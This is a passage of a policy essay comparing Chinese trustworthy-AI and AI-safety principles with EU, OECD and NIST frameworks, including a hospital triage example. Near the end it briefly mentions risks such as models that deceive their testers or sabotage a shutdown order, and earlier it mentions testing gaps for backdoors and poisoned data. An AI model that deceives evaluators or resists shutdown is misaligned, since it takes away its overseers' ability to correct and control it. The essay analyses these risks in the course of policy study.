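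In the January draft guide, TC260's secretariat asks designers to build in explainability, fairness, robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy protection and value alignment. Apart from value alignment, the list resembles CAICT's. But the secretariat calls all of these "inherent 安全 capabilities" (内生安全能力), and the guide never uses the term 可信人工智能 (trustworthy AI).

TC260 does not keep to this contrast consistently, because it also uses 安全 for a single quality. Version 3.0 kept the four adjectives from 2024 (安全、可靠、公平、透明), in which 安全 is only the first item, and the official aim of version 2.0 listed "safe" and "trustworthy" as equals. The committee also uses 可信 in its everyday sense when it warns that bad training data lowers the 可信度, or credibility, of a model's output.

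CAICT's January 2026 report does not fit the pattern either. It draws on both the 2021 white paper and a 2022 framework for AI 安全, and it does not place 可信AI under AI 安全 or the reverse. The thesis describes fairly well how the two bodies arrange their documents, but it is a poor guide to what the terms mean in a given sentence.

Outside both bodies, the broad sense of 可信 is still common. A month after version 3.0 came out, the philosopher Fang Hongqing (2026) listed the usual requirements for trustworthy AI in *如何让人工智能可信？*, an essay for Guangming Daily, with 安全 first, followed by reliability, fairness, transparency and others. The essay discusses Xi Jinping's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference that AI should become humanity's "trustworthy tool" (可信工具). TC260's principle on international cooperation repeats another line from Xi that the essay quotes, on coordinating strategies, rules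 and standards, but none of TC260's five principles mentions the trustworthy tool.

Fang objects that a list of qualities doesn't explain why those qualities make AI trustworthy. He proposes that a trustworthy system must be competent at a specific task under specific conditions, and that its makers and users must use that competence for a legitimate purpose. On this view, a diagnostic program that often errs is untrustworthy even if a doctor can easily switch it off.

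Fang also thinks that people show trust in a system when they stop checking it. Once a system has done well in thorough testing, people hand the task over, because nobody can re-examine all its work on every use. TC260's first principle provides for cases where that trust turns out to be misplaced. The two ideas are compatible, and Fang insists that a doctor who delegates the reading of scans cannot delegate responsibility for the diagnosis. But they are hard to combine in daily work, because a person who has stopped checking is badly placed to exercise final authority. Fang asks which skills users need to keep and when a person must step back in, and the takeover button in the January guide doesn't resolve either question.

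### From framework to standard

The frameworks are not binding, so their effect depends on the standards that follow, which can come quickly. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. One labelling standard is mandatory. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding rules much faster than the United States will with its own voluntary guidance.

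Risk grading is following the same route. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. The January guide already uses the five levels and refers readers to national standards for the grading method.

The trustworthy AI principles have been taken up less fully. The January guide includes human control, in the words 以人为本，可管可控 (people-centred, manageable and controllable), but as the last of six basic principles, after benefit to humanity, graded protection, capability, testing and adjustment. TC260 (2026) chose "benefiting humanity, serving society, and promoting sustainable development" as the core principles for its ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026. This wording is nearly the same as the January guide's first principle and mentions neither human control nor trustworthiness.

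The authorities issued the national standard on generative AI services in April 2025, five months before the appendix existed, so the standard cannot have drawn on it. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, highlights the standard's added detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. This detail has more to do with CAICT's concern for privacy than with control.

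Testing is another obstacle. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said after the release of version 3.0 that China still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). In the same report, Li Yangchun, from a research institute that helped to draft version 3.0, described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Tang Ning, an industry representative, added that trade bodies could turn shared experience into group standards, some of which could become industry or national standards.

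Human control is most likely to become a legal duty through the mandatory standard on agents, whose drafting the government approved in July 2026. If the drafters include a takeover or shutdown requirement, companies will have to meet it whether or not the standard uses the word 可信.

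## How the Chinese principles compare with trustworthy AI in Europe and the United States

### The foreign definitions

The European Commission's expert group on AI, 52 people from universities, companies and civil society, defined trustworthy AI in April 2019. Under its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a system must be lawful (it complies with all applicable laws), ethical (it adheres to ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and socially, since even a well-meant system can do harm by accident. The group derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements:

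- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines are voluntary. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is binding, and its first article lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes. However, the Act does not define "trustworthy" and mentions the seven requirements as a set only in its preamble. Several of them, including human oversight, data governance and transparency, did become legal duties for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. These duties were mainly due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

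In May 2019, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles for the "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI": inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability.

China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose ministers adopted the OECD's five AI principles almost word for word in June 2019. China thereby endorsed the principle that AI developers should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. In 2024, the OECD added a clause to its own version, absent from the 2019 G20 text, that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that threatens undue harm.

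In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes trustworthy AI systems as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, so a cancer detector that misses tumours is not trustworthy even if it protects patients' records well.

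President Biden put "trustworthy" in the title of his October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later issued his own, which made American dominance in AI the goal. In his July 2025 action plan, he told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change from its framework. At the UN that September, his science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the US would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, as AI Safety in China reported.

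The retreat is incomplete. NIST's framework lasted longer than the order, and Trump had promoted "trustworthy AI" in federal agencies in his first term. APEC, which includes both the US and China, also mentioned "trustworthiness" in its AI initiative of autumn 2025. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from May 2026, the former White House official Julian Gewirtz said that Anthropic's Mythos model had recently made the administration take AI safety more seriously. However, he was talking about dangerous capabilities, not fairness or explainability.

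### The lists side by side

The table compares these lists with the Chinese ones. Its last source column draws on both the trustworthy AI principles and the aims and risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), because TC260 discusses many of the same qualities in terms of risks to reduce.

| Subject | EU group, 2019 | OECD and G20, 2019 | NIST, 2023 | CAICT, 2021 | TC260, 2025–26 | Comparison |
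| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | robustness and safety | robustness, security and safety | valid, reliable, safe, secure, resilient | reliable and controllable | an aim | shared |
| Explanation | transparency | transparency and explainability | explainable, interpretable, transparent | transparent and explainable | an aim; opaque algorithms are a risk | shared |
| Privacy | privacy and data governance | under human-centred values | privacy-enhanced | privacy protection | data leaks are a risk | shared |
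| Fairness | non-discrimination and fairness | fairness | harmful bias managed | diversity and tolerance | an aim; bias is a risk | shared |
| Responsibility | accountability | accountability | accountable | clear responsibilities | duties for developers, providers and users | shared |
| Society and environment | a requirement | growth and well-being | among possible harms | no separate group | jobs and energy are risks | shared, except by CAICT |
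| Human control | agency and oversight | room for human decisions | no separate characteristic | a design feature | final human authority | same word, different meaning |
| Values | fundamental rights | human rights and democratic values | civil liberties, among possible harms | no separate group | value alignment | same word, different meaning |
| Cut-off of foreign technology | none | none | none | none | a supply-chain risk | only TC260 |

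Because of the overlap in the first five rows, an engineer could move from a Chinese company to a European one and recognise most of the checklist. These rows are also the easiest to agree on, since every government wants reliable software. The disagreements are about who has a claim on the system and who may direct it.

### Rights and sovereignty

The EU group started from individual rights and derived requirements for AI systems from them. A patient or job applicant can assert these rights against whoever runs the system, including the state.

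China's international counterpart is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which China (2025) submitted to a UN panel in Chinese and English. According to 新华网, TC260's first two frameworks were meant to carry it out. The initiative's Chinese text uses 权利, the usual word for a right that someone can claim, only for countries, which have equal rights to develop and use AI. For people it uses 权益, "rights and interests", which it attributes to humanity and to "various groups". It doesn't use 人权, the ordinary term for human rights.

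The one character is weak evidence by itself, because 权益 is a normal legal term in China and appears in the title of the consumer protection law. The initiative also opposes discrimination and the theft of personal information. But it contains nothing that individuals could invoke against their own government. Many of its provisions are ones that governments could invoke against one another. It calls on companies that supply AI abroad to respect the other country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also opposes using AI to interfere in another country's "social systems", or blocking its access to the technology through "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers American controls on chip exports.

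None of the foreign lists has a principle like this. Under it, a Chinese company selling medical software in Germany must give German patients the protections EU law requires, and patients elsewhere only those their own law requires, which may be very little. A government outside the OECD could still reasonably prefer this principle to rules written by richer countries. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the July 2026 World AI Conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought China's new World AI Cooperation Organization might appeal to such governments. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that Beijing would honour the principle when it was inconvenient. She gave the example of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

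### Whose control and whose values?

In the EU guidelines, "agency" concerns the people who use an AI system or are affected by it, who should be able to make informed choices, while "oversight" concerns the people who supervise it. They can do this by approving each decision, by monitoring the system and intervening, or by deciding whether to use it at all.

TC260's first principle leaves final authority with "humans". A system that obeyed a ministry or its manufacturer and ignored its user would satisfy that wording. It would not formally meet the European requirement, which also protects the user's autonomy, although the AI Act does not cover military or national security uses.

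The 2023 initiative also linked human control to trust. In its English version, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build "trustworthy AI technologies" that people can review, monitor and trace. The Chinese text uses the same four adjectives as the 2019 principles, with 可信赖 (trustworthy) again last. The Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 repeats these adjectives, but its English version translates 可信赖 as "reliable", so a search of the English texts for "trustworthy AI" will miss the idea there.

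Value alignment raises a similar problem, because an engineer has to align the system with somebody's values. The initiative lists peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom as the common values of humanity. The G20 text refers to "democratic values". Neither text defines democracy, so a one-party state and a parliamentary democracy could both sign them.

China's binding rules are more specific. Since 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and block content that incites people to subvert state power. A model that meets this standard will refuse some questions that Europeans would regard as protected political speech. In the United States, an order of July 2025 requires models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but it covers only those that the government buys. The EU group again relied on fundamental rights,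 which are set out in a charter that courts can interpret.

### An illustration: the hospital agent

A hospital might use an agent to sort emergency patients by urgency and book their treatment. If the agent learned mostly from men's records, it could put a woman who comes in with nausea and exhaustion near the end of the queue, even though she is having a heart attack.

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency triage as high-risk. Once the duties for such uses apply, the developer will have to check the training data for gaps like this one, keep logs, and design the agent so that staff can overrule its ranking or stop it safely. The hospital will have to assign trained staff to oversee the agent and tell patients about it. A public hospital will also have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

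Under TC260's approach, the hospital would first grade the agent. The medical setting and the agent's freedom to book treatment by itself would probably put it at "major", the fourth of the five levels that SESEC lists. The hospital would then need a matching safety rating, a takeover button, a backup and yearly tests. Given TC260's warnings about agents, a careful developer would also restrict the agent's permissions, so that it could book a heart scan but not rewrite the patient's history. Bias is on TC260's list of risks, so a thorough test under either system should reveal the gap in the data.

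The woman's options after the decision differ more. In the EU, she could ask the hospital to explain what part the agent played, and complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. In China, Framework 2.0 calls for complaint channels, as Geopolitechs notes, but the framework is voluntary, so she has no claim under it if the hospital doesn't provide one. She would do better to rely on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects their interests, and refuse a decision that a machine made alone. On this point, Chinese and European law are closer than the two lists suggest.

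A nurse in either country could stop the agent if she noticed the mistake and the hospital had authorized her to do so. A European regulator could order the supplier to fix or withdraw the agent. A Chinese regulator could also intervene, but only under some other law, because the framework gives it no powers.

Regulators can respond to an AI system's mistake only if they learn of it. The AI Act requires suppliers to report incidents that seriously harm someone's health. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies also include notifying regulators of significant incidents. But *AI Safety in China* describes three kinds of incident in the guidelines, namely harmful content, data breaches or tampering, and cyberattacks, and an error in triaging a patient doesn't fit any of them.

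### Convergence or difference?

In MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, found CAICT's five groups of principles close to the OECD's and almost identical to a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte. CAICT had devoted a section of its white paper to foreign initiatives, including projects at IBM and the Linux Foundation. Sheehan thought that, through this interest in foreign work, debates abroad about surveillance and privacy could reach Chinese policymakers even when direct American criticism had no influence on them.

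Hong Yanqing made a similar claim for TC260's work. He said in China Daily that with Framework 2.0 China was "responding to consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good", according to Jiang. He gave the example of labelling and tracing AI-generated content, where he saw the framework as in line with American and European approaches. Experts abroad also treat the framework as part of a common effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among new resources for managing risk, alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's reporting framework.

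Sheehan's evidence about CAICT is strong, because the white paper shows where its ideas came from. Hong's claim is weaker for the trustworthy AI principles themselves, whose content is less international than their name. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes them as a response to "the risks of technological loss of control", which was not the OECD's focus in 2019.

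Four years after the MacroPolo article, Sheehan and Scott Singer argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that China's priorities differ from those in Europe and the United States. They wrote that concern about political content did more to motivate China's binding rules than concern about privacy, discrimination or jobs. They also wrote that the party fears AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control".

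Sheehan said on ChinaTalk in May 2026 that the Chinese authorities regulated information from 2021 to 2023, through rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. They then promoted AI throughout the economy, and have only recently turned to social effects such as addiction to human-like chatbots. He added that Chinese labs, already busy with compliance work, do far less voluntary testing for frontier risks than American ones.

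This explains the binding rules well but the trustworthy AI principles less convincingly, because censorship depends on filters and gains little from a human veto at critical stages. The remark about the party's control is also an inference. An AI beyond all human control would be beyond the party's control too, but that doesn't show that TC260 meant "party" when it wrote "human". People involved in the process gave Sheehan a more modest account in September 2025. They said that misuse and loss of control were on the agenda, but that they had not yet formed a view on either.

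### Xi's remarks on loss of control

Xi Jinping raised 失控 (loss of control) in the July 2026 conference speech in which he called for AI to be a "trustworthy tool". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina that this was his first known mention of it as a risk specific to AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general.

Arcesati was cautious about what he meant by "controllable", which in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She saw no clear sign that China's leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers do. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal had published an essay that seemed to treat human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. That is closer to the European idea of agency than to the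 off switch, though the essay was about humanity and the EU group was thinking of individuals.

She did find one possible hint that Xi is concerned about how models are designed, in his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). But TC260 was already using both words as headings for its risk categories in 2025. The inherent risks in Framework 3.0 include poorly labelled training data and interrupted chip supplies as well as models that deceive their testers. The phrase is therefore better evidence that the top leadership had picked up TC260's vocabulary than that Xi has a view on alignment.

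Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, noted that Xi gave these risks a prominent place, whereas leaders had usually left safety to the end of a speech. She linked the change to the progress of Chinese models. In her view, officials could treat model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, but a country near the frontier that wants to lead on governance has to address other countries' concerns. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

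Schaefer expected tighter regulation, with more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. The speech called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response, and in September TC260 included all three in its principle on trustworthy application. Regulators could use tests before release to look for models that sabotage a shutdown order or discuss forbidden politics. Companies will learn which matters more to regulators when they see which failures delay a release.
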